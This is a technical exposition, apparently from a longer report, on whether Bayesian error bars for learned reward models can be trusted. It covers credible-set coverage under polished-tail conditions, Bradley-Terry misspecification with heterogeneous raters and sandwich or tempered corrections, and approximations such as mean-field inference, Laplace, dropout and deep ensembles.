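Szabó and colleagues also ran simulations, in which the data were noisy readings of the function's integral. Their bad truth had heights of 8, 2 and −2 at waves 1, 3 and 50, and zero at every other wave up to 2⁶⁴. They plotted its credible sets at n = 20, 50, 1,000, 60,000, 500,000 and 5,000,000. They report very bad coverage along a subsequence of sample sizes, with very narrow sets around estimates that were far from the truth. They also tested a good truth with no long gaps, whose height at wave i was i^(−3/2) sin(i). The plotted sets covered it well at all four sample sizes, up to ten billion, without being enlarged.

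### Polished tails and the inflation factor

Since no method can cover every truth and still adapt, Szabó and colleagues ask which truths the tuned posterior does cover. Their answer is the polished tail condition. For fixed constants L₀, N₀ and ρ ≥ 2, it requires

$$\theta_N^2+\theta_{N+1}^2+\cdots \;\le\; L_0\,\big(\theta_N^2+\cdots+\theta_{\rho N}^2\big)\quad\text{whenever } N\ge N_0.$$

The condition requires all the detail from frequency N upward to be at most L₀ times the detail between N and ρN. For heights i^(−3/2) and ρ = 2, the detail from N upward is about 4/3 of the detail between N and 2N at every large N, so the condition holds easily. The truth with the gap violates it whenever N lies between 6 and 50, because the waves from N to 2N all have height zero while later ones do not.

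They prove in Theorem 3.6 that, for given constants, there is an inflation factor L such that the ball of radius L times the credible radius has coverage tending to 1, uniformly over all truths with polished tails, so coverage is honest over this declared class. The radius also stays at the best possible order for the usual smoothness classes, so the sets achieve this coverage without being uselessly large.

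In the proof, the polished tail condition keeps â between two fixed bounds with probability tending to 1, and the gap between the bounds is at most a multiple of 1/log n. Changing a by that much changes the rate n^(−a/(1+2a)) only by a constant factor. The bias, the noise and the credible radius are then of the same order, and a large enough L makes up for the constants. Without the condition, the range of possible â can be much wider, and the radius may shrink faster than the bias.

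The theorem does not give a usable value of L, which depends on L₀, ρ and the largest smoothness the tuning may choose. In the example with the gap, the radius must be multiplied by about 1.5 to reach 95% coverage at n = 1,000,000, but a factor of 1.1 is more than enough at n = 100,000,000. Nickl prefers the weaker norm because of this practical drawback, while Ghosal considers the factor acceptable in exchange for coverage. An overseer could estimate L by simulation, but the result would depend on which truths the simulation includes.

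Coverage can also fail because tuning does not affect the first wave, whose prior variance is 1 whatever a is. If the first height is large enough, coverage is near zero, as in the one-mean example. Szabó and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the first height is zero, and mention a slightly changed prior as an alternative. Overseers should check for parts of their own models that the tuning does not affect, such as an overall offset with a fixed prior.

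### Are the bad truths rare?

Szabó and colleagues give three arguments that truths without polished tails are few. The topological argument depends on how one measures the distance between functions. In the ordinary distance, truths with and without polished tails are equally common in the sense that both kinds come arbitrarily close to every function, because changing a function's distant tail hardly moves it. In a finer distance that weights detail by smoothness, functions that fail the stricter requirement of self-similarity, described below, form a "nowhere dense" set, meaning that they do not fill even a small region. But we cannot measure the finer distance from data, because the data do not show the tail.

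The minimax argument is that removing the bad truths does not make estimation easier, because the best achievable worst-case error keeps the same order, or improves by at most a logarithmic factor for some classes. The remaining functions are therefore still varied and hard to estimate. The argument gives little information about how many functions were removed, or whether an overseer is likely to encounter one.

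The third argument is the most likely to persuade a Bayesian. With probability 1, a function drawn from any of the priors has a polished tail for a large enough N₀, so anyone who believes one of the priors already accepts the condition. However, people tune a prior because they don't believe any particular one. All the priors in the family also make the heights shrink steadily on average, which rules out long gaps by construction. Finally, N₀ varies from draw to draw, but the theorem requires a single N₀ for the whole class.

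Rousseau raises the related difficulty that a function can have a polished tail in one basis (the set of waves used to write it down) but not in another. Rousseau thinks this is inherent to the Bayesian approach. In the rejoinder, Szabó and colleagues agree and say that a function is well behaved only relative to a method. That is a fair answer for a model with an explicit basis, but nobody has written down the basis for a neural network, so it is hard even to state which true functions the tuned error bars would cover.

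Rousseau also defends being "slightly dishonest", which means starting from sets of the best size and then working out which functions they cover honestly. The credible set has the right coverage on average over the prior, and an honest set that must cover every function will often be much wider than necessary. This seems sensible for a scientist who wants a good picture of a curve, but it suits oversight less well, because a radius that is too small lets bad outputs through, while one that is too large only loses some good ones.

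In one of the discussions, Low and Ma built bands by drawing 2,000 functions from the tuned posterior, keeping the 95% closest to the mean, and taking the highest and lowest values at each point. They tried five test functions with 500 simulated datasets each. On four of the functions, the bands contained the whole curve 93% to 99% of the time. On the fifth, a constant with a narrow triangular spike, coverage fell from 55% with 1,024 observations to below 40% with 8,192. In 95% of datasets, the band missed the curve on no more than about 4% of the interval.

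Low and Ma consider this good performance because their criterion allows a band to miss a small part of the curve. A frequentist band designed for that criterion contained the whole spike function 91% of the time at the smaller sample size, but only 30% at the larger one. However, the missed 4% could contain the outputs that matter most to an overseer.

Tuning a prior on the marginal likelihood can make it too smooth for an interval at a single point. The method estimates smoothness averaged over the whole function, but a pointwise interval needs a prior that is rougher by as much as 1/2, as with fixed priors. Szabó and colleagues cite later work by Szabó showing that subtracting 1/2 from â before computing the interval can preserve coverage. They add that the full loss of 1/2 is a worst case and that the ordinary method's intervals may still cover the true value for many functions.

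### How weak the condition can be

The polished tail condition generalises an older one, self-similarity, which requires a function to look about equally rough at coarse and fine scales. Bull (2011) studied self-similarity for confidence bands in *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions*. Bull calls a function deceptive if it appears to belong to one smoothness class but belongs to a rougher one. The bias depends on the function's behaviour at small scales, which the data do not show. If the function is self-similar, the analyst can infer that behaviour from larger scales.

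Bull writes functions as sums of wavelets, which are localised waves sorted into levels of increasing fineness. In every stretch of levels from j to ρj, at least one wavelet must reach a fraction ε of the largest height the function's smoothness class allows. Bull constructs a band that adapts and is honest over all functions that meet this condition. The user must choose ε and ρ, and Bull suggests doing so from knowledge of the field or by convention, as with the 95% level.

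This condition cannot be weakened much for bands. Bull proves that if the stretches may grow even slowly in relative length at higher levels, no band can both adapt and keep its coverage. This holds even if the sample size needed for good coverage is allowed to depend on the true function. Some functions have to be ruled out no matter how much data is collected.

An honest adaptive confidence ball can exist even with much longer gaps in detail than a polished tail allows. *A sharp adaptive confidence ball for self-similar functions* (Nickl and Szabó, 2014) requires enough detail between waves N^(1−ε) and N, so a larger ε gives a weaker condition. Nickl and Szabó prove that such a ball can exist if ε is below s/(2s + 1/2), where s is the smoothness, and that none exists in general if ε is above 1/2. For s = 1, the first limit is 0.4. At N = 10,000, a polished tail with ρ = 2 needs detail between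 about waves 5,000 and 10,000, while with ε just under 0.4 the detail can lie anywhere between about waves 250 and 10,000.

Nickl and Szabó set the radius of their confidence ball by splitting the data. They use one part to produce the estimate and the other to measure its squared error directly, over a range of frequencies that extends well past those the estimate needs. Marginal likelihood tuning cannot match this. They say that empirical Bayes does need the stronger condition, and that hierarchical Bayes behaves similarly. An overseer who has the choice should therefore prefer an error bar measured on separate data to one produced by the same tuning as the estimate. The measured error bar still relies on an assumption about detail beyond the range it checks, but a weaker one.

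### Tuning other kinds of prior

These results concern one family of priors, and practitioners tune many others. One common choice fixes the smoothness a and tunes only the prior's overall scale, which is closer to what a trainer does with weight decay. In the rejoinder, Szabó and colleagues prove that tuning the scale by marginal likelihood also gives honest coverage over polished tails, provided the credible sets are inflated. But the sets can be larger than necessary if the truth's smoothness exceeds a + 1/2. With a = 1/2, the error shrinks no faster than about n^(−1/3), however smooth the truth is.

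Another option is to tune the number of terms in the model. Rousseau and Szabo (2016), in *Asymptotic frequentist coverage properties of Bayesian credible sets for sieve priors*, study priors that first choose a number k and then give k coefficients a distribution. They cover regression, density estimation and classification, the last of which is the closest to a reward model trained on which of two answers a judge preferred. Let b(k) be the squared distance from the truth to the nearest model with k terms. Their general polished tail condition is

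$$b(R_0 k) \le \tau\, b(k), \qquad \tau < 1,$$

for every k from some starting value up to roughly the number of terms the data can support. Multiplying the number of terms by R₀ must cut the squared approximation error by at least a fixed proportion. This version needs no basis of waves, only a sequence of models and a distance, although the sequence still determines which truths pass.

When the marginal likelihood chooses the number of terms, credible sets need an inflation factor proportional to √log n instead of a constant, even for truths that meet the condition. The marginal likelihood penalizes each extra term by about half of log n, so the tuning leaves terms out until the squared bias reaches roughly k log n / n, where k is the number of terms kept. The squared radius is only of order k/n, so the bias exceeds the radius by a factor of about √log n. Ignoring constants, that factor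 is 3.0 at n = 10,000 and 3.7 at n = 1,000,000. In regression, Rousseau and Szabo prove that without this inflation, coverage tends to 0 for some quite typical truths, with no gaps or deceptive functions involved. An overseer should be especially wary of error bars from a model whose size was chosen by marginal likelihood or by the Bayesian information criterion, a common approximation to it.

### The same gap in a learned reward

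Szabó and colleagues observe that these sets always extrapolate into aspects of the truth that the data do not show, and that honest uncertainty requires prior assumptions about those aspects. Polished tails are one such assumption. A dataset cannot confirm it, because two functions that differ only in those aspects produce nearly the same data.

In a learned reward, fine detail means differences between similar answers. A polished tail would mean that if tiny edits can change the true reward a lot, moderate edits usually change it noticeably too. This could plausibly fail. Rewording a medical answer may hardly affect its quality, while changing one digit of a dose makes it dangerous. If the training comparisons mostly pair answers written independently, they will show the coarse differences but very few of the dangerous small ones. Tuning would then favour a smooth reward function, with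 narrow error bars on the reward for the answer with the altered dose.

Robins and van der Vaart repeat Ker-Chau Li's point that in a regression with fixed inputs, everything an analyst concludes about the function away from those inputs comes from the model, not the data. This applies here, so more comparisons of the same kind will not provide the missing data, though pairs that differ in one important detail would.

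An overseer can check a tuned prior by simulating true rewards that are flat over moderate edits but change sharply with small ones, with the sharp changes just too fine for the dataset to resolve. The tuning must be repeated on every simulated dataset, because holding it fixed hides the failure. The overseer can also refit the real model on growing subsets of the data and record the tuned smoothness or penalty strength each time. In the example with the gap, â rose from 1.40 to 1.75 and then dropped to 1.02, and between the last two sample sizes the estimate moved by more than the earlier 95% radius. A sudden drop in tuned smoothness, or an estimate that jumps outside its earlier error bars, suggests that the smaller subsets missed some detail. A steady record is weaker evidence that nothing was missed, because the next gap may begin just beyond what the largest dataset can resolve.

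## Checking the likelihood when the model is wrong

The likelihood describes how the data arose, and the usual description is false for human preferences. A Bradley-Terry model treats every comparison as an independent draw from one rule that all raters share. Real raters disagree, carry their habits from one comparison to the next, and sometimes prefer the longer answer whatever its quality. The model is therefore misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters describes the process that produced the data. More data usually reduces the influence of a bad prior in a small model, but it does not correct a bad likelihood and can make its intervals much worse.

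Misspecification can cause two separate failures. The posterior may have the wrong width for the quantity it is centred on, or it may be centred on a quantity that the overseer did not ask about. Statisticians have good methods for correcting the width, but these mostly do not fix the second failure.

### Where the posterior settles

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved what happens to a posterior when the model is wrong. Let p₀ be the density that really generated the data and p_θ the density that the model assigns under parameter θ. The relative entropy between them is

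$$K(\theta) = E_{p_0}\!\left[\log \frac{p_0(X)}{p_\theta(X)}\right],$$

which is the average log-likelihood lost by using p_θ in place of the truth. Let θ* be the value that makes this loss smallest. If the model is smooth, the prior has positive density around θ*, and enough data can distinguish θ* from distant values, then for large n

$$\Pi(\cdot \mid X_1,\dots,X_n) \approx N\!\big(\hat\theta,\ \tfrac1n V^{-1}\big), \qquad \hat\theta \approx N\!\big(\theta^*,\ \tfrac1n V^{-1} D V^{-1}\big).$$

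The left-hand statement describes the posterior for one dataset, and the right-hand one describes how the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ varies over repeated datasets. V is the curvature of K at θ*. D is the covariance of the score, which is the derivative of one observation's log-likelihood at θ*. The product V⁻¹DV⁻¹ is called the sandwich covariance because D sits between two copies of V⁻¹.

If the model is correct, V and D both equal the Fisher information, the sandwich covariance reduces to V⁻¹, and credible sets have their stated coverage in large samples. If the model is wrong, V and D can differ, and the posterior's spread depends only on V while the estimate's actual variability also depends on D. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022), a review, gives the sandwich covariance as a lower bound on the variance of unbiased estimators when the true model is unknown,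 so using a different unbiased estimator would not justify an interval narrower than the sandwich allows.

Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, replaces the result's technical smoothness conditions with the requirement that the log-likelihood and the log of the prior density be concave. The log-likelihood is concave for a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. For models with infinitely many parameters, *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* gives conditions under which the posterior still concentrates around the closest distribution, at a rate that depends partly on how much prior probability lies near it. A guardrail whose list of theories omits the true one faces a related problem.

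### Two failures in one small model

Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate the width failure with a model that assumes observations are normal with unknown mean θ and variance 1, when the real variance is σ². Here V is 1 and D is σ². The posterior still concentrates around the true mean, but its 95% interval extends 1.96/√n to each side, while the sample mean has standard deviation σ/√n. If σ² is 4, the interval contains the true mean only 67% of the time, which is the probability that a standard normal variable falls within 0.98 of zero. If σ² is 1/4, coverage is 99.99%.

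*Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) studies posteriors that replace the true distribution of the data with a normal one that has the right means and covariances. Despite the wrong likelihood, the parameter that brings the model closest to the true distribution is the true one, but credible sets need not match confidence sets even in the large-sample limit.

The target failure occurs, for example, when the variance really is 1 but every observation is 0.1 too high. A preference dataset would have such an offset if all raters scored long answers slightly too high. The posterior settles on θ + 0.1, and its width is exactly right for that quantity but doesn't ensure correct coverage of θ.

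| Observations | Coverage if variance is 4 instead of 1 | Coverage if there is an offset of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 11.5% |
| 10,000 | 67% | practically 0% |

The offset is a tenth of the standard deviation of one observation. It equals one standard error of the mean at n = 100 and ten at n = 10,000. A trainer who validated the interval in a pilot study of 100 observations would find coverage slightly below the nominal level, but with a hundred times more data the interval would almost never contain the true value.

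### Raters who disagree

Suppose 70% of raters put answer A above answer B by 1 unit of reward, while the other 30% put B above A by 3 units. The average difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so B is better on average. If each rater chooses with the Bradley-Terry probabilities for their own rewards, majority raters pick A 73.1% of the time and minority raters pick it 4.7% of the time, so A wins 52.6% of comparisons. A model with one shared reward difference matches that win rate only if the difference is log(0.526/0.474), or 0.104, in A's favor.

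With 10,000 independent comparisons and a prior too weak to affect the result, the 95% interval runs from 0.065 to 0.143, entirely above zero, although the average is −0.2. Such intervals cover the average about 67% of the time with 100 comparisons and 0.2% of the time with 1,000.

This happens because the sigmoid flattens strong preferences. Tripling a preference from 1 unit to 3 raises the chance of acting on it only from 73% to 95%, so the minority's stronger feelings barely show in the labels. The sandwich covariance doesn't reveal the problem either. A single win probability describes these labels perfectly, so V equals D and the corrected interval is identical to the original.

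Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give the general theory in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or what instructions they received. They prove that, when there is hidden context, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to give every answer its own reward. They also model raters as choosing without noise. In the example above, noiseless raters would pick A 70% of the time, and the fitted difference would be 0.85, even further from the average.

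The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A few users need the grant badly, but the learned reward is higher for answers that leave it out.

Even with hidden context, the fit orders answers by average utility if the differences between raters act like noise with the same distribution for every answer and a mild further condition holds. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this, but they also prove that no algorithm using only comparisons can always recover that order, even with unlimited data. The labels in the example could also have come from raters who all put A above B by 0.104, and pooled comparisons of A with B can't distinguish the two cases.

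This does not make −0.2 the true value. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to a group with extreme preferences could be dangerous, and an average does this when a small group's preferences are strong enough. Also, a rater's reward difference in a Bradley-Terry model measures how consistently that rater chooses, so the minority's 3 could mean that they care more or only that they pay closer attention. Nobody can say whether an interval covers the reward until someone decides whether the reward should represent the average, the majority's view or something else.

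θ* also depends on which pairs the trainer collects. Suppose every rater puts another answer, C, 1 unit below B. A trainer who compares only A with B and B with C will estimate that A scores 1.104 above C, and will predict that A wins 75% of comparisons with C. A trainer who compares A with C directly will find that A wins 65%, which implies a score difference of 0.63. With enough data, both trainers would report negligible uncertainty, even though their estimates differ for the same two answers and the same raters. A correctly specified model would give the same estimate whichever pairs the trainer chose.

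Aggregating labels before training also changes the value being estimated. If the dataset records the majority verdict of three independently drawn raters, A's win rate rises from 52.6% to 53.9%, and the fitted difference rises by half, from 0.104 to 0.156. Hahami and colleagues blame the Bradley-Terry loss for a more extreme version of this problem, in which preferences of 0.51 and 0.99 become the same hard label, and they suggest a different scoring rule. The labels seem more at fault, because the usual loss also accepts fractional labels and is smallest, on average, at the correct probability.

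Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that outputs a distribution of utilities for each answer, meant to show how much the answer's value varies with the hidden context. They tested it on a public dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in utility when the model was trained on the helpfulness half, 77% when it was trained on the harmlessness half and 53% when it was trained on both. The drop shows that the method can detect a mixture of criteria without seeing which instructions each rater had.

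Another test of the method used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. Scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its utility distribution cut this to 13% in the better version of the method, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Scoring by the average of the same distribution raised the figure to 32%, so the improvement came from using the bottom 1%. The spread of the distribution measures disagreement and does not shrink to zero with more data. An overseer can use it to penalise contested answers but should not read it as epistemic uncertainty.

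### Labels counted more than once

Most preference datasets contain many comparisons from each rater. Multiplying the likelihoods of all the comparisons treats them as independent, so a rater's habits count as new evidence each time they appear.

Let A and B now stand for two styles of answer, and suppose the 10,000 comparisons come from 500 raters who each judge 20 pairs. About 39% of the variance in a single label comes from the rater's group. The variance of the estimated win rate is therefore 1 + 19 × 0.39, or about 8.5, times the variance under the model, so the data contain about as much information as 1,180 independent comparisons.

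The posterior interval keeps its old width, and the probability that it contains 0.104, the value on which the posterior settles, falls to about 50%. An interval with the correct width would run on average from −0.010 to 0.218, which includes zero, so the evidence that A beats B in a typical comparison is much weaker than it looked. With either interval, coverage of the average difference stays near zero.

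### A posterior that is slow to reach its target

The limit theorem concerns large samples, and a misspecified posterior can need a very large sample before it behaves as the theorem predicts. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found this slow convergence in ordinary linear regression with no outliers. A longer version from 2014 describes the experiments in full.

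Each data point in the experiment depended on a fair coin toss. On tails, the inputs were independent standard normal draws, and the outcome was 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise of variance 1/20. On heads, every input and the outcome were zero. The fitted models' only false assumption was that the noise variance was the same everywhere. Analysts would normally welcome the zeros, since they lie exactly on the true regression line. The posterior averaged over models with 0 to 50 inputs, and in a second run over models with 0 to 100. The best model had four inputs and the correct coefficients.

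When the noise was constant, standard Bayes performed excellently. With the zeros added, it favoured models with far too many inputs, predicted badly, and underestimated its squared errors. It recovered only at very large sample sizes, and recovery took longer when the larger models were available. Grünwald and van Ommen infer from their experiments that it might never recover with unlimited inputs. The experiments don't prove this, but Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved a similar failure for a more artificial classification problem.

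This happens because a mixture of bad models can imitate the varying noise. When every input is zero, the coefficients on the inputs have no effect, so a model with a small noise variance very confidently predicts an outcome close to zero and gains likelihood from each of these points. At the other points, uncertainty about dozens of coefficients widens the prediction enough to cover the larger noise. The mixture therefore assigns the data higher probability than the best single model, which Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. The log-likelihood on new data looks good while the predicted averages are poor, so an overseer who checks only log-likelihood would miss the problem.

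They describe their set-up as "evilly chosen" and say that further study is needed to find out whether real data behave this way. Preference datasets do mix trivially easy comparisons with hard ones, but these experiments did not include a preference model, so the result is only a reason to test for the effect in reward models.

### Repairs to the width

A common repair is to temper the likelihood by raising it to a power η, usually below 1:

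$$\pi_\eta(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)^{\eta}\,\pi(\theta)$$

In a small model with plenty of data, this leaves the centre almost where it was and multiplies the posterior precision by η. If the variance is 4 instead of 1, η = 1/4 gives exactly the right width. In the example with 500 raters, the right value is about 0.12. But a single exponent rescales every direction equally, so if one reward weight varies more than the model implies and another varies less, no value of η will give both their stated coverage.

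Choosing η is the hard part. Grünwald and van Ommen use a method called SafeBayes. For each candidate η, it predicts each data point from the earlier ones by drawing parameters from the tempered posterior, then adds up the expected log losses. It keeps the η with the lowest total. In the regression experiments, SafeBayes consistently picked values below 1 and avoided the overconfidence. It needed only about twice as much data as in the correct-model case, as expected when half of the points are uninformative. Tempering fixes this slow kind of target failure, where the model contains the right answer but the posterior puts its weight elsewhere.

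SafeBayes is not designed to give correct coverage, though, and it can leave an interval too narrow. In the model with assumed variance 1 and real variance 4, under a flat prior, the posterior mean is the same for every η, so the total loss depends on η only through the posterior variance. Both are smallest at η = 1, so SafeBayes keeps the standard posterior and its 67% coverage. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in a supplement that tempering cannot handle some kinds of misspecification. Tuning for prediction can even make the posterior narrower. Melev and Kauermann cite evidence that Bayesian neural networks predict better when the data are overcounted, which amounts to η above 1.

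Ulrich Müller proposed a more direct correction, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centered at the estimate θ̂ with the sandwich covariance. This corrects the width in every direction if the sample is large enough to estimate D. When labels are correlated, the analyst must add up the scores within each rater and then measure how the totals vary between raters. Treating each comparison's score as independent would repeat the original mistake.

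Jonathan Huggins and Jeffrey Miller's bagged posterior doesn't require a formula for D. The analyst resamples the original data with replacement to make many datasets of size n, computes a posterior from each, and averages the posteriors. The average has a variance of roughly V⁻¹/n, from the spread within each posterior, plus V⁻¹DV⁻¹/n, from the variation between their centres. This sum always exceeds the sandwich covariance, so the intervals are wider than necessary in large samples. When the model is correct, the variance is twice what it should be and a 95% interval has 99.4% coverage. *Variational bagging* (2025) applies bagging to approximate posteriors to address the same mismatch between the posterior and sandwich covariances.

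The next table shows the earlier examples with these repairs applied. The last two columns use the 500 raters, and the sandwich and bagging calculations treat each rater as one unit.

| Method | Mean, variance 4 instead of 1 | Fitted difference, 0.104 | Average difference, −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | 67% | 50% | below 0.1% |
| Tempered, with the ideal η | 95% | 95% | below 0.1% |
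| Sandwich posterior | 95% | 95% | below 0.1% |
| Bagged posterior | 97% | 96% | below 0.1% |

If the analyst resamples single comparisons instead of whole raters, bagging raises coverage of the fitted difference only from 50% to 66%. None of the methods improves coverage of the average difference, because they all centre their intervals in the same place. The "robust" intervals an overseer reports after applying the sandwich correction are robust for θ*, which may be the wrong quantity.

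### Modelling the raters

To move the centre, one has to change the likelihood. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, do this by giving all raters one shared reward r and letting their reliability vary. A rater with characteristics x prefers answer a₁ to a₀ with probability

$$\sigma\big(s(x)\,[\,r(a_1)-r(a_0)\,]\big),$$

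where s(x) is large for careful raters, near zero for careless ones and negative for those who tend to choose the worse answer. They estimate r and s by alternating between the two, and build confidence intervals from the Fisher information, widened to allow for the uncertainty in s. These are frequentist intervals with no prior, but they rely on the likelihood just as a posterior does.

In simulations with three reward weights and 200 to 600 comparisons, the 95% intervals for individual rewards had coverage between 92% and 95%, and coverage was close to 95% for all of them at the largest sample size. Liu and colleagues generated the data from the model itself, so the simulations test the algorithm and the large-sample approximation, but not what happens when raters differ in ways the model doesn't assume.

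The mixed raters differ in whether they favour A or B. If x records each rater's group and the majority's scale is set to 1, this model fits the comparisons of A with B perfectly by giving A an advantage of 1 and the minority a scale of −3. The estimate moves from 0.104 to 1, further from the average of −0.2. Liu and colleagues interpret a negative scale as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour, which is reasonable if the minority has misread the task. If the minority wants something else, the model treats a disagreement as an error and puts a narrow interval around the resulting estimate.

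Liu and colleagues also fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from 1,500 people in 75 countries, about 28 per person, and treated the comparisons as independent. They made the pairs from scores, so a rater who scored three answers to one question produced three comparisons, and the first two often determine the third. If any two labels from the same rater had a correlation of only 0.05, a 95% interval for a quantity that every comparison informs equally would have about 80% coverage. The correlation affects intervals for rater characteristics more, because a rater's age is the same in all of that rater's comparisons. The reported effect of being aged 55 to 64 on reliability is 0.283, with an interval from 0.277 to 0.289, which looks far too precise for 1,500 people.

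The natural correction would be a sandwich covariance clustered by rater, but there are too few raters for the number of weights. The reward has 2,048 weights, and 1,500 raters supply at most 1,500 independent score totals. The estimated D would therefore have zero variance in at least 548 directions, and the corrected intervals would have zero width there. Liu and colleagues' theory also assumes that the number of weights stays fixed as the data grow, whereas this application has about 16 training comparisons per weight.

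Liu and colleagues also miscalculate the interval for the difference between two answers' rewards. They add the variances of the two rewards, on the grounds that different language models wrote the answers. But both rewards use the same estimated weights, so their errors are correlated regardless of which models wrote the answers. When the answers have similar features, most of the error cancels in the difference, so the interval is much too wide. In one of their examples, the estimated rewards are 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference runs from −1.138 to 1.183.

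Their intervals may still be useful for ranking. When they chose the best of 20 to 128 answers by the lower confidence bound instead of the estimate, a separate reward model gave the chosen answers a higher average score in 17 of 20 comparisons, though the gains were mostly small. Better choices do not require correct coverage, because multiplying every interval's width by the same factor would change the coverage but only make the selection more or less cautious.

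### Telling the failures apart

An analyst can check the posterior's width by refitting the model on resampled raters. If the estimates vary more across refits than the posterior implies, the posterior is too narrow. In the example with 500 raters, they would vary 2.9 times as much as it implies. In models small enough to allow it, comparing estimates of V and D also checks the width, although agreement between them gives no information about the target.

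Repeated judgments by the same rater can reveal disagreement between raters, but many datasets lack the records needed to identify them. If a rater judges the same two styles twice, the mixed population gives matching answers 70% of the time, while raters who all shared a difference of 0.104 would match only 50% of the time. Without rater identities, the analyst can fit the model to some kinds of pairs and test its predictions on others. For A and C, the model predicts a 75% win rate, but the raters give 65%. Both gaps persist as the data grow. Simulations can show how much such a mixture would damage coverage, but only if the analyst generates labels from raters who disagree with each other and judge repeatedly, then fits the usual model, because labels drawn from the fitted model will always make it look correct.

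An error that all raters share is harder to find. If everyone overrates long answers by the same amount, each rater is self-consistent, the comparisons are consistent across pairs, and V matches D. Conformal methods that set interval widths from held-out comparisons will not reveal the bias either, because those comparisons also contain it. Finding it requires a measurement that does not depend on those raters' preferences, such as an expert checking whether the longer answers are more accurate.

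## Checking the approximation in Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles

Even with a sound prior and likelihood, nobody can compute the exact posterior over the weights of a large network. Bayes' rule divides by p(D), an integral over every possible setting of the weights, which has no closed form and too many dimensions to evaluate numerically. The posterior also has many separate peaks, or modes, because very different weights can fit the data about equally well. Practitioners therefore use an approximation that is easier to compute, and the error bars they report come from that approximation rather than the exact posterior.

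Theory is of little help in judging these error bars. *The surrogate Gibbs-posterior of a corrected stochastic MALA* (2023) calls coverage guarantees for Bayesian neural networks "a longstanding open problem" and attributes the difficulty to the complicated relationship between a network and its weights.

### Five stand-ins for the posterior

Markov chain Monte Carlo comes closest to the real posterior. It starts from one setting of the weights and takes random steps, designed so that in the long run the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The saved positions serve as posterior draws, and the spread of their predictions measures epistemic uncertainty. An exact sampler also has to reject some steps to correct for their finite size. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) explain that this correction requires smaller steps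 as the number of weights grows, so the chain explores slowly. Even good samplers fail to reach many modes of the posterior.

Sommer and colleagues' method usually trains 12 ordinary networks, starts a chain from each and leaves out the correction. Each chain takes 50,000 steps to warm up and 10,000 to collect samples. They acknowledge that these shortcuts bias the samples, and their measure of how well each chain has mixed stays well above the usual limits. Their largest network had 106,190 sampled weights, about a ten-thousandth as many as a billion-weight network.

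Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The analyst picks a family of simple distributions q over the weights and finds the member that maximises

$$E_q[\log p(D \mid \theta)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(\theta)).$$

The first term measures fit to the data, and the second measures how far q departs from the prior. The common mean-field version gives each weight an independent normal distribution. *Bend to Mend* (2025) cites a theorem that the mean-field version loses the correlations between weights and understates their variances, so its intervals can have too little coverage.

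The effect on predictions depends on the input. If a model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₁ and x₂ were nearly equal in almost all the training data, the data determine the sum of the weights well but their difference poorly. If each weight has posterior variance 1 and the correlation between them is −0.9, the mean-field approximation gives each weight a variance of 1 − 0.9², or 0.19.

For a familiar input, with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the exact posterior variance of the output is 0.2 and the mean-field variance is 0.38. For an unusual input, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the exact variance is 3.8 but the mean-field variance is still 0.38. If the exact posterior has 95% coverage, the mean-field interval has 99% coverage for the familiar input and 46% for the unusual one, so testing only on familiar inputs would make the method look cautious.

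The Laplace approximation starts from a network trained in the usual way and fits a normal distribution around its weights. The covariance is the inverse of the curvature of the negative log posterior at those weights. The approximation describes a single mode and assumes that it is bell-shaped. The full curvature matrix of a large network is too big to store, so practitioners simplify it. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) keeps only the diagonal. In the two-weight example, keeping only the diagonal gives exactly the mean-field answer, including its 46% coverage.

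Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random share p of the network's units at each training step. The Monte Carlo version keeps doing this after training, runs the same input through many times and uses the spread of the outputs. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani interpreted these runs as draws from an approximate posterior. But suppose an output is the sum of contributions c₁, c₂, … from the units, rescaled to keep the average unchanged. Its variance under dropout is

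$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j c_j^2,$$

which does not depend on the number of training examples. With 100 contributions of 0.1 each and p = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.33, whether the network learned those weights from a thousand examples or a million. In an ordinary small model, the posterior standard deviation would shrink about 32-fold between the two. A variant called concrete dropout learns p during training, which removes a manual choice but doesn't guarantee coverage.

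The members of a deep ensemble have the same design and training data, so they disagree only because of their random starting weights and, usually, the order of the data. If training has a single best solution, members trained to completion all reach it and don't disagree. For example, a Bradley-Terry model with fixed features and weight decay has a log posterior with one peak, so ten members trained to completion would have identical weights and zero spread, even if they were trained on only ten comparisons.

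### A coverage theorem for the last layer

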